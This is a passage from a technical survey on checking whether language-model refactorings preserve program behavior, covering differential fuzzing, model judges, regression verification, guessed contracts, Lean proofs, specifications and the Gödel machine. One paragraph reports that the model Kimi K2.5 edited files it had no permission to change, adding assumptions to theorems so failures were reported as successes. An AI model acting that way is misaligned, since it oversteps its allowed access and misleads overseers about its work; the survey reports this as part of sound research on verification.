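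MiniCode also includes ten pairs of larger packages, written by a language model, with about 6,400 lines of code and 100 tests each. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the code longer in all ten cases, and all the tests still passed in seven. In a typical failure, it wrote a shared library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again instead of calling the library. Current models are much stronger, so these failure rates are probably out of date.

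In a smaller experiment, Kovačič and colleagues measured how the choice of library affects later tasks. They modified REGAL, an earlier library-learning system that used GPT-3.5, to choose its library by generating five candidates and keeping the one with the shortest description length. With the same model and method of grouping programs, the share of new drawing tasks solved rose from 49.3 to 69.9 percent, and that of new tasks about dates rose from 90.2 to 94.7 percent. Tests on the refactored programs alone could not have predicted these gains.

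## Refactorings of ordinary code by language models

Librarian accepts a refactoring if it passes enough unit tests, but tests cover only a few inputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used far more inputs to measure how often language models change what code does. They had six models rewrite Python code from three standard collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short functions, and APPS contains whole programs. They used one prompt to request faster code and another to request simpler code. Both prompts included an instruction to return the original code if the model could not improve it safely.

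Dristi and Dwyer compared each rewrite with its original by differential fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs, runs both versions on each one, and compares the outputs. They used 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program. The inputs have to be ones the code is meant to handle, because it doesn't matter whether two sort routines fail in the same way on a list that mixes numbers with text. GPT-4 had written descriptions of the valid inputs for an earlier study, and people had checked them.

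| Model | Refactorings that changed behavior |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| Codestral | 35.1% |

The rate was about 26 percent for both kinds of refactoring, although simplifying code usually takes smaller edits than speeding it up. It was higher for APPS (32 percent) than for MBPP (25 percent) or HumanEval (22 percent). These figures exclude the 830 of 4,368 refactorings that timed out or did not compile.

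The collections' own tests missed 202 of the 933 refactorings that changed behavior, or about 22 percent. The tests in APPS missed a slightly larger share than those in MBPP, even though APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has 3. If all the refactorings that survived fuzzing also pass their tests, a developer who accepts every refactoring that passes would find that about 7 percent of the accepted ones are wrong.

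All six models are now old, and it is unclear how much better current ones are. *REFINE* (2026) reports that refactorings by newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, usually keep public method signatures, exception handling and conditionals. But it describes checks for these features as proxies that do not prove equivalent behavior.

### What two thousand matching runs establish

If two versions of the code give different outputs on the same input, they are not equivalent, and anyone can check this by running both on that input. If 2,000 randomly drawn inputs all give matching outputs, one can only be 95 percent confident that the versions disagree on less than about 0.15 percent of inputs drawn the same way. For a function of one 32-bit integer, the versions could still disagree on more than six million inputs.

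Some bugs affect only one input. Suppose a refactored function gives a different result only for the most negative 32-bit integer, which has no positive counterpart of the same width. A run of 2,000 random inputs has about one chance in two million of including it. Real fuzzers do better, because many try extreme values and look for inputs that reach new branches. But agreement on the inputs they test doesn't prove that two functions are equivalent, so Dristi and Dwyer's rates are best read as lower bounds.

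### Asking another model

Another option is to show both versions to a language model and ask whether they are equivalent. This needs no test inputs or formal definition of the programming language, and it works on code that uses networks, threads or undocumented libraries. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly recognized 48 of 50 behavior-preserving refactorings, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B recognized 43. However, a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 50 out of 50, so accuracy on pairs that behave differently matters just as much.

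*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models correctly identify equivalent programs and how often they correctly identify different ones. It used human solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Java and Python. A pair counted as equivalent if both solutions passed every test, and as different if only one did. When both programs were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 80 to 84 percent of the equivalent pairs and 83 to 93 percent of the different pairs. Mistral-7B classified all the equivalent pairs as equivalent, but also at least 97 percent of the different pairs.

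o4-mini did worse on harder problems. It wrongly accepted 5.5 percent of differing pairs at the easiest level and 33.3 percent at the hardest. Its answers were also unstable: in 18 percent of 900 comparisons, three identical requests did not all get the same answer. Sun and colleagues gave 81 comparisons that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash as well, and all three models failed on 24 of them. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark, since 17 of the 72 failures that Sun and colleagues analyzed by hand came from problems with the expected answers.

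A refactoring usually differs less from its original than two people's solutions to a contest problem differ from each other, so judging refactorings may be easier. But *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) found that even simple changes to the code sharply reduced the accuracy of leading models.

A judge with these error rates can still be useful. Suppose 260 of 1,000 refactorings change behavior, which is roughly Dristi and Dwyer's rate, and the judge does as well as o4-mini did on Python. It would accept 592 of the 740 good refactorings and 18 of the 260 bad ones. Bad refactorings would fall from 26 percent of the total to 3 percent of those accepted, but the judge would wrongly reject a fifth of the good ones. This estimate is rough because it combines two quite different datasets.

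A solver that fails to find an answer reports the failure, but nothing distinguishes the 18 bad refactorings from the others that were accepted. A judge's rejection is easier to check if it includes an input on which the two versions supposedly differ, because running both on that input shows whether they do.

### Proving a function equal without opening its calls

Regression verification aims to prove that two versions of a program agree. Godlin and Strichman introduced a tool for it in 2009, and it relies on the fact that most edits leave most functions alone. Take this refactoring:

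```
old:  cost(x) = fee(x) + fee(x)
new:  cost(x) = 2 * fee(x)
```

The tool replaces `fee` in both versions with the same unknown function U. The solver assumes only that U gives equal results for equal arguments, which is the congruence rule from e-graphs. Since U(x) + U(x) equals 2 × U(x) for any U, the two versions of `cost` return the same result. The proof does not use the body of `fee`, which could be thousands of lines long. If the edit had also changed `fee`, the tool would first have to prove the two versions of `fee` equal.

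The same method can handle recursion:

```
old:  sum(n) = if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum(n - 1)
new:  sum(n) = if n = 0 then 0 else sum(n - 1) + n
```

The tool assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the outer calls then agree. This proof by induction on call depth covers every n for which both versions finish. A loop can be rewritten as a recursive function, so the method can also cover loops without Alive2's limit on the number of iterations.

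It can also raise false alarms. If the old code calls `max(a, b)` and the new code calls `max(b, a)`, the results are the same, but the solver can choose a U for which the order matters and report a difference that does not exist. The solver can avoid this if it is given a fact about `max`, such as that the order of its arguments does not matter.

### Contracts guessed by a model

A contract supplies this kind of knowledge. It states what a function requires of its inputs, which memory it may change, and what is true when it returns. People rarely write contracts for ordinary C code, so Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, have a language model guess them. One of their examples is a function that trims a box by 2. The old version forgot to trim the height, and the new version fixes this:

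```
old:       out.w = in.w - 2    out.h = in.h
new:       out.w = in.w - 2    out.h = in.h - 2
contract:  changes only out.w and out.h
           on return, out.w = in.w - 2
```

The function's caller reads only the width, so the fix should not affect it. The contract is partial, since it does not specify the height. A verifier for C called ESBMC then has to prove two claims:

1. The old function always satisfies the contract.
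2. For every result that the contract allows, the new function's result agrees with it on the parts that the caller reads.

The first claim implies that the old function's actual result is one the contract allows. The second implies that the new function's result matches it in every part the caller observes.

A bad guess makes one of these proofs fail. If the guess is that the width falls by 3, the first proof fails. If the guess is only that the width gets smaller, the first proof succeeds, but the contract allows widths that the new function never produces. The second proof then fails, which causes a false alarm. A contract whose requirements no input can meet would make the first proof succeed trivially, so a separate test reports such contracts as inconclusive. No guess can therefore produce a false proof if ESBMC is sound, but this guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions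 terminate.

When the first proof fails, the model receives ESBMC's counterexample and can revise its proposed contract. With up to five attempts, three models each produced usable contracts for 36 to 40 of 51 small C programs. Charalambous and colleagues then tested the whole method on EqBench-C, a set of 272 pairs of C programs. They used contracts only for pairs that the verifier could not decide without them.

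| Method | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| Contracts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| Contracts by Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| Contracts by Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

These counts follow the benchmark's labels, some of which are wrong. Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs labeled equivalent that differ, so some of the alarms counted as false were correct. The one false proof concerns two functions that agree on every input where the old one terminates, and the method is meant to prove only that.

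The results support the claim that bad guesses do no harm, but they are discouraging for certifying refactorings. Contracts by Claude Opus 4.8 led to 35 more verdicts, 9 correct and 26 false alarms. For all three models, every additional correct verdict identified a real difference, so by the benchmark's labels the contracts added no correct proofs of equivalence. More than 60 percent of the pairs remained undecided.

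### When the code changes under an existing proof

A proof that a function meets its specification may no longer work after the function is refactored. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring*, tested this with a benchmark called RefactorProof. They applied five kinds of refactoring to small Lean functions with formal specifications. An ordinary program made the edits, so the results do not measure how well language models refactor. For each edit, they used a fixed list of methods in Lean to try to prove that the new function equals the old one on every input. If one of the methods worked, they ran the old correctness proof, unchanged, on the new function.

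| Refactoring | Proved equal | Supplied proofs that still worked | Model-written proofs that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the result before returning it | 180 of 181 | 100% | 100% |
| Move the body into a helper function | 178 of 179 | 2% | 10–25% |
| Swap operands, as in a + b → b + a | 50 of 122 | 18% | 55–61% |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 32 of 32 | 67% | 88–100% |
| Move the "else" branch into a helper | 18 of 18 | 18% | 20–25% |

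Lean proved equality for 458 of the 532 edits. Nearly all the failures were operand swaps in recursive functions, which often need a proof by induction that the fixed list of methods could not supply. The benchmark supplied proofs for 46 of its easier tasks, with a median length of one line. The other proofs were written by three specialized models that solved at most 16 percent of the tasks. On tasks with both kinds of proof, the model-written proofs survived more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points, but this comparison covers only 21 to 25 very simple functions.

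Moving code into a helper barely changes the program, but it broke almost all the supplied proofs. A Lean proof is usually a script of commands, which typically begins by replacing the function's name with its body. After the refactoring, the body is only a call to the helper, so the code that the next command was written for is no longer there. Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to the script for 139 of the failures, and this repaired 109 of them.

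The equality proof offers another way to keep the guarantee, by the same rule that lets merge sort inherit what someone has proved about insertion sort. Write S(x, y) for "y is a correct result for x". Then:

```
old theorem:   for every x, S(x, old(x))
equality:      for every x, old(x) = new(x)
new theorem:   for every x, S(x, new(x))
```

Lean never has to run the old script on the new code, so it does not matter how the old theorem was proved. But the old function and its proof have to stay in the project, and a developer who wants to delete the old function still has to repair the script or write a new one. Mandiga and Li kept the equality proofs out of their survival test to measure the scripts themselves.

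### Half a million lines in eleven days

The functions in these experiments are much smaller than the programs agents now rewrite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work in 11 days, with about 64 copies running at once, which would cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in wide use.

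The port was meant to keep Bun's behavior apart from fixing bugs, particularly memory errors. Nobody proved that it did. The evidence consisted of tests and reviews:

- **Tests.** Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux it made about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, without skipping or deleting any.
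- **Reviews by models.** Two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong. Sumner also read much of the code himself.
- **Fuzzing.** After the merge, a fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, counting only the regressions that someone noticed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but has a different meaning. In one case, an assertion contained a call that added a file to a list. Zig makes the call in every build, but Rust removes this kind of assertion from release builds, so the file was added only in debug builds.

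Another regression shows how easily tests and fuzzers can miss a difference. When Bun read UTF-16 text that began with a particular two-byte mark and had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte and the Rust version crashed. Purely random bytes would meet both conditions about once in 130,000 tries, so 2,000 tries would probably not reveal the problem.

### Libraries, threads and the outside world

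Both languages have compilers based on LLVM, so one could try comparing matching functions with a tool like Alive2. But for much of Bun, the source code alone does not determine what the program does.

Libraries are one reason Bun's port to Rust is hard to verify. Bun includes a JavaScript engine, a database and an encryption library, all written in C or C++, and none of the evidence for the port includes a formal description of them. Treating their functions as unknowns avoids the problem only when both versions make the same calls in the same circumstances. One bug that Claude's reviewers caught before the merge involved libuv, a library for input and output. When Bun calls libuv to close a pipe, libuv keeps using the pipe's memory for a short time after the call returns. The new code freed that memory too soon, because Rust frees memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes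 out of scope. The code compiled and looked reasonable, and a tool could prove it wrong only with a description of what libuv does after the call returns.

Multithreaded code is also hard to check because two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. Fuzzing is less reliable because the same program can give different answers on the same input, so a mismatch does not prove that the versions differ. A proof has to cover every interleaving, but the methods in this section compare functions as if nothing else were running.

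Charalambous and colleagues handle input and output by treating whatever the outside world returns as part of the input, and they give both versions the same responses. This works if the two versions make the same requests in the same order, but many useful refactorings change the requests. If an agent replaces two reads of a file with one, the two versions behave the same only if nobody changes the file between the reads, and a verifier cannot establish that from the code of either version.

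## Behavior-changing edits and the specifications they need

Comparing the Zig version of Bun with the Rust version cannot separate bug fixes from regressions, because both show up as inputs on which the two versions behave differently.

The rewrite that averages two 8-bit numbers without overflowing has the same problem. An equivalence check rejects it because it correctly gives 200 for a = b = 200, where the old code overflows. If an agent had instead proposed `a/2 + b/2`, rounding each half down, the check would have rejected it with the same counterexample, because this version also gives 200. But this version is wrong whenever both numbers are odd. For 3 and 5, it gives 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4. Counting the input pairs on which each fix differs from the old code doesn't show which fix is right either. The correct fix differs on 32,640 pairs and the faulty one on 40,768.

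What separates them is a specification: return the whole-number part of (a + b) / 2, with a + b computed without wraparound. The largest possible sum is 510, which fits in nine bits, so a tool can do the addition in nine bits and ask an SMT solver for a violation:

```
s = a + b                  (in nine bits)
s / 2  ≠  (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

No values satisfy this, so the new code is correct for all 65,536 input pairs. If the tool puts the old code on the right-hand side instead, the solver can return the counterexample a = b = 200. With `a/2 + b/2` there, it can return a = 3 and b = 5. None of these checks uses the old program as the reference for correct behavior.

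### Forms of specification

A full contract pairs a precondition P with a postcondition Q. A program f meets it if P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)) for every input x. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of removing the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the array's size. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k stay the same, and each later element moves one place to the left. Contracts are easy to get wrong because a missing clause causes no error message. Without the third clause, a program that removes position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could return 1, 2, 9, 9.

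A slow reference program can be easier to write. One task in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result does not fit. The reference program reverses the digits using integers of unlimited size and then compares the result with the limit, so it never has to deal with overflow. The code under test uses 32-bit arithmetic and has to detect overflow as it goes. However, a reference program fixes one answer for each input, even where several would be acceptable. For example, if two routes across a map are equally short, a new route planner fails the check when it picks a different one from the reference program.

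A specification can also list properties that the answer should have, which is a good way to catch mistakes but a poor way to define the right answer. For the average, swapping a and b should change nothing, the average of a number with itself should be that number, and the result should lie between a and b. The old code violates the second property at 200, so this list exposes the bug. But the list doesn't define the average, because a program that returns the smaller of the two numbers also has all three properties.

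A relative specification keeps the old program as the standard except on certain inputs. If D picks out the inputs on which behavior should change, and S is a specification for those inputs, the new program must satisfy:

```
if not D(x):   new(x) = old(x)
if D(x):       S(x, new(x))
```

For the average, D is the condition a + b > 255, and S requires the true average. A relative specification can also describe how the output should change. For the sort routine that now removes duplicates, it could require the new output to be the old output with repeats removed, so nobody would have to define sorting.

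Relative specifications are short because the old program supplies most of the detail, but they also preserve every mistake it makes outside D, including mistakes nobody has noticed. They need particular care in programs that keep state between requests. If a bug fix changes what a server stores after one request, the server's answers to later, ordinary requests may change too, in which case D has to describe sequences of requests.

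### Splitting a mixed edit

Agents often refactor code and change its behavior in the same edit. Checking the whole edit against a full specification may be a lot of work, and checking it against the old code will fail because the behavior has changed. Splitting the edit allows the refactoring to be checked against the old code, so only the behavior change needs a specification.

One way to certify a behavior-changing edit is to split the inputs, as the relative specification does. For the average of two eight-bit numbers, a solver compares the new code with the old code on the 32,896 pairs whose sum fits in eight bits, and with the specification on the other 32,640, which make up D. Theorems about the old program's result for a particular input outside D also hold for the new program.

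Edits can also be split into steps. Suppose an agent replaces insertion sort with merge sort and makes the routine drop duplicates. It can supply an intermediate program that uses merge sort and keeps the duplicates:

```
insertion sort  ->  merge sort  ->  merge sort, then drop repeats
          same behavior       new behavior
```

The first step preserves behavior, so it needs a certificate of refinement but no new specification. The second step adds one short pass over a sorted array, and only this pass has to meet a specification. The intermediate program never has to run outside the checker. The agent must not be able to change the specification during the first step. Mandiga and Li enforced this in their refactoring tests by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, before and after each edit.

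This saves more when the remainder is smaller. If D covers every input, a relative specification is just an ordinary one. A weak S lets an agent do almost anything on inputs in D, so a reviewer should read D as closely as S.

Developers can also add new requirements while the old ones still apply. Goswami describes a version of the video game Pong in which someone added a requirement that the ball's horizontal speed be at least half its total speed. According to the project's records, the ratio was 0.481 before the repair and 0.500 after it. All 21 existing tests passed both before and after the repair, so they would never have revealed the problem. The earlier evidence remained valid for the repaired game, and the new requirement needed one more piece. Goswami's method chooses evidence for a given list of requirements, but he leaves open how to find the complete list.

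### Specifications that accept too much

A sorting contract that requires only ordered output accepts a program that always returns an empty list. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this program, but not every wrong one. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects wrong programs like these for a sorting task. The table shows which of them each of three postconditions would accept.

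| Program returns | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same elements equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Only the first element | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| The right number of zeros | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| The input backwards | rejected | rejected | rejected |

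A precondition can be so strong that no input satisfies it. If a contract requires n < 100 and someone adds n > 100, no input meets both conditions. The statement "P(x) implies Q(x, f(x))" is then true for every program, including one that crashes. Such a specification is called vacuous, and its proof is trivial.

An agent trying to finish a proof may introduce this kind of fault itself. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it had no permission to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, so the researchers had a program restore the original text.

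Sosso and colleagues were auditing CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 short tasks with specifications written by people. They judged 80 of these specifications faulty, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a pitfall of writing logic in Lean. Missing parentheses accounted for 12. Suppose a specification should require that

```
length is right  and  (i < n  implies  element i is right)
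```

Without the parentheses, Lean groups the formula as "(length is right and i < n) implies element i is right". A program that returns a list of the wrong length makes the first part false, so the whole formula is true. In 15 other cases the author wrote "and" instead of "implies". "If n is positive, the result is n" became "n is positive and the result is n", which no program can satisfy when n is negative.

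A successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right. Faults that weaken a specification are more dangerous than faults that make it impossible to satisfy, which tend to show up as failed proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 13 of the 17 tasks whose faults seemed to weaken the specification, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks. (The total is 81 because one more task had a faulty helper function.)

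### Testing a specification

A specification can have tests of its own. For the array example, Ye and colleagues check that the postcondition accepts [1, 2, 4, 5] as the result of removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. They also check that it rejects three wrong results, each violating a different clause: [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an early element, and [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong last element. The precondition must reject k = 5, which lies outside the array.

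Randomly chosen wrong outputs are usually too easy for a specification to reject. Bai and colleagues had one set of models write candidate specifications and another model write wrong programs that exploited weaknesses in those specifications. They kept an output if it differed from the correct one but a candidate specification accepted it. This produced an average of about 1,114 wrong outputs per VERINA task, compared with about 13 in the original benchmark. The model calls for the whole expansion cost $58.89.

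Wrong programs also help judge the tests. In Bai and colleagues' example, the test input 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 distinguishes six of the seven wrong programs from a correct sort. The seventh reverses its input, which gives the right answer for this list, so the tests need another list to catch it.

A tool can detect a vacuous precondition by using a solver to find an input that satisfies it. If none exists, the specification needs repair before anyone attempts a proof. Every allowed input should also have at least one acceptable output. Proving one real program correct against the specification establishes this, even if the program is far too slow to use.

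These tests are still needed when a new specification is compared with a trusted one. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. If each specification is impossible to satisfy on some input, no program satisfies either, so they count as equivalent however different they are. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Comparing the specifications on each input separately would prevent this.

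None of these checks establishes what people wanted, so somebody still has to review the specification. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, made this review easier by having a model restate each written requirement in a readable, semi-formal style before turning it into checks on C code. An engineer can compare the restatement with the original. The models they used, now old, sometimes misread the requirements, and the researchers concluded that human monitoring was still critical.

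### How well models write specifications, code and proofs

Most benchmarks of verified code supply the model with the specification. *P³* (2026) compares eight such benchmarks, and only VERINA and CLEVER require the model to write the specification as well as the code and proof.

When Ye and colleagues released VERINA in 2025, proofs were by far the hardest part. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of tasks, correct specifications for 52.3 percent, and successful proofs for only 4.9 percent. Agents that can run Lean and read its error messages have since done much better on proofs. In a preliminary experiment by Sosso and colleagues, an agent built on Claude Code proved 159 of the 183 VERINA tasks whose supplied specification and code were correct.

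Progress on VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust, has been even faster. In results reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18 percent of problems, correct specifications for 48.31 percent and accepted proofs for 13.95 percent, with one attempt at each. It completed all three for 5.29 percent. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark's specifications and code. The proofs cost $1,792 in total, and the median proof took 3.4 minutes.

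This comparison somewhat favors the newer model. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own tool, which translates Rust into Lean, whereas the original task uses Verus, a Rust verifier. Their agents could also submit up to 40 versions of each proof, although 944 of the 1,325 passed on the first submission. But Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs in Verus. For short programs with a given specification, proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

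The specifications also had to be translated correctly. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications by running them on correct and deliberately altered cases. For the rest, they relied mainly on review by an agent, and for 178 of these the agent reviewed only a sample of 40. They found no wrong or weakened specifications, but these checks are weaker evidence than the proofs.

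Scores for writing specifications depend heavily on how the benchmark judges them. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all of them. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and let R be the postcondition a model wrote. Then R is sound if

for every x and y: P(x) and R(x, y) imply Q(x, y)

and complete if P(x) and Q(x, y) imply R(x, y). Their evaluator first tries to prove these statements and then falls back on tests, which settle most cases in practice. CLEVER requires a proof of equivalence with the reference.

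| Model | Benchmark | Specifications judged correct | Method of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | VERINA | 68.8% | About 19 test cases per task |
| GPT-5.5 | VERINA, expanded by Bai and colleagues | 44.4% | About 1,600 test cases per task |
| GPT-5.5 | VeriContest | 48.3% | Correct and altered test cases |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CLEVER | 36.6% | Proof of equivalence with the reference |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CLEVER | 91.3% | The agent's own assessment |

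With more tests, GPT-5.5's score fell by 24 percentage points for specifications and by about 11 for code (from 96.8 to 86.2 percent). Many specifications that passed the original tests were therefore wrong.

The two rows for CLEVER cover the same 161 specifications. Claude attributed 66 of the failed equivalences to errors in the reference and 22 to a different but defensible reading of the task, and it blamed its own specification alone in 9. The CLEVER team confirmed the errors in the references, so the 36.6 percent proved equivalent is too low an estimate of how many specifications were valid. The 91.3 percent figure is less certain because the agents judged the validity of their own specifications, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. On the 80 tasks with sound references, Claude proved equivalence for 72.5 percent of its specifications and considered 87.5 percent valid,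 which gives a narrower range.

End-to-end results vary in the same way. By CLEVER's own criterion, the best agent completed 59 of 161 tasks, compared with one in the original evaluation. When Claude was allowed to prove its code against its own specification, provided the agents considered that specification valid, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. For VERINA's end-to-end test, Ye and colleagues instead require a proof against the reference specification, because a model could otherwise write a specification that duplicates its code and trivially prove the two equal.

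Newer models may score higher on specifications, as they do on proofs. The tasks are also short, self-contained functions, which are much easier to specify than a change to a large program.

### Reading specifications instead of code

The main argument for specifications is that people can read them faster than code. The earlier estimate of 25 lines of specification for 5,000 lines of code assumes a large program. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. A specification does not always reduce the amount to read, since VERINA's longest specification has 62 lines and its longest program has 38.

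Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025), in *Dissect-and-Restore*, argue for keeping specifications simple even when this makes proofs harder. In their example, a program finds the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The specification requires that some run have this sum and that no run have a larger one. It defines a sum as the first number plus the sum of the rest, whereas the program keeps a running total from the left. The verifier could not prove by itself that the two agree. Defining the sum from the other end would help the verifier but make the specification harder to read, so they suggest keeping the clear definition and having AI prove that it is equivalent to the one that suits the verifier. This advice looks better now that models write such proofs easily.

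Critics can reply that the hard part was always working out what people want, and that a formal specification only moves this problem into writing the specification. CLEVER supports this objection, because half of its specifications were faulty even though they describe small, familiar functions and people wrote them carefully for a published benchmark. A short formula can be harder to read correctly than longer ordinary code, particularly when its meaning depends on where omitted parentheses would go.

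A sentence in ordinary language can also be formalized in more than one way. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three formal versions of "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another treats "passed some exam" as a single property of the student, and a third brings in grades. All three are defensible, but the second cannot express which exam a student passed. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 CLEVER tasks, it wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 were provably equivalent to the reference.

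Moving the problem from the code to its specification is useful if the specification is smaller and tools can search it for mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 independently identified 77 of the 81 flawed CLEVER tasks, so models can catch many faults that human authors miss. But no tool can choose between two defensible readings. One CLEVER task asks for a program that recognizes valid dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy, but doesn't make clear whether single-digit months and days are allowed. An agent that notices this can ask the person who requested the program whether 3-4-2000 should count as valid, and that person can answer without reading any logic.

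## Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

A specification for sorting or averaging describes the acceptable outputs for each input. When an agent rewrites itself, its developers usually want the new version to do better than the old one on future tasks, which is harder to state. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving a claim of this kind.

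### The Gödel machine

The machine runs two programs at once. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The replacement may overwrite almost any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

Proofs start from axioms stored in the machine, which describe:

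- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the software the machine starts with
- how the environment may respond, perhaps only as a set of possible probability distributions
- the rewards the machine can receive and the costs of its actions, including computation
- the utility function, for example the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability

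Describing the software inside the software is not circular, since a program can print its own source code.

The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record what part of the memory currently contains. No invalid step can get in. The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem:

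```
utility if the machine switches at time t
    >  utility if it does not switch at time t
```

The machine then waits until t and runs the replacement.

"Does not switch" means the machine keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward per hour. It has found program A, which would earn two units per hour, and ten more hours of searching would find program B, which earns three. Waiting for B yields 10 + 990 × 3 = 2,980 units. If A deletes the proof searcher, switching to A yields only 2,000, so the target theorem is false. If A keeps the searcher running at the same speed, the machine earns two units per hour for ten hours and then switches to B, which yields 20 + 2,970 = 2,990. The theorem is then true, but the machine still has to find a proof of it.

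Schmidhuber calls every such switch "globally optimal" because its utility is higher than that of waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. The argument is short, since not switching already includes everything the searcher might find later. The comparison is only with waiting for the machine's current searcher, so if that searcher is slow, a modest improvement can be optimal in this sense even if better programs exist.

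The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in practice they must also be true. Consistent axioms that wrongly describe the environment can still lead to a valid proof in favor of a disastrous switch. The utility function matters just as much, because the machine will replace it only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

### Why nobody runs one

The proof might be easy for some rewrites, since it only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install. A certificate that the faster subroutine refines the old one would supply much of the proof for this change.

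Most changes to an agent are harder to judge. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that giving a coding agent another tool may help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. The axioms could list every parameter of the model, but nobody knows how to derive the agent's success on future tasks from those parameters, and nobody has a formal description of the tasks.

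Finding proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls with length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular program of ten instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10^17. If that program takes one second to write the proof, the search needs roughly 10^17 seconds, or three billion years. The method is optimal only up to a constant factor, which here is about 10^17. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but only after it finds a first useful proof. Schmidhuber suggests giving it helpful theorems as extra axioms but leaves open which ones to choose.

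Some improvements also can't be proved, however long the machine searches. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine ignores a rewrite if the statement that it is beneficial is one of these.

Schmidhuber's paper gives a design but reports no implementation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, mentions an early attempt, in 2012, to find a workable architecture. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have since replaced proof with statistical approximations.

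### The Darwin Gödel Machine

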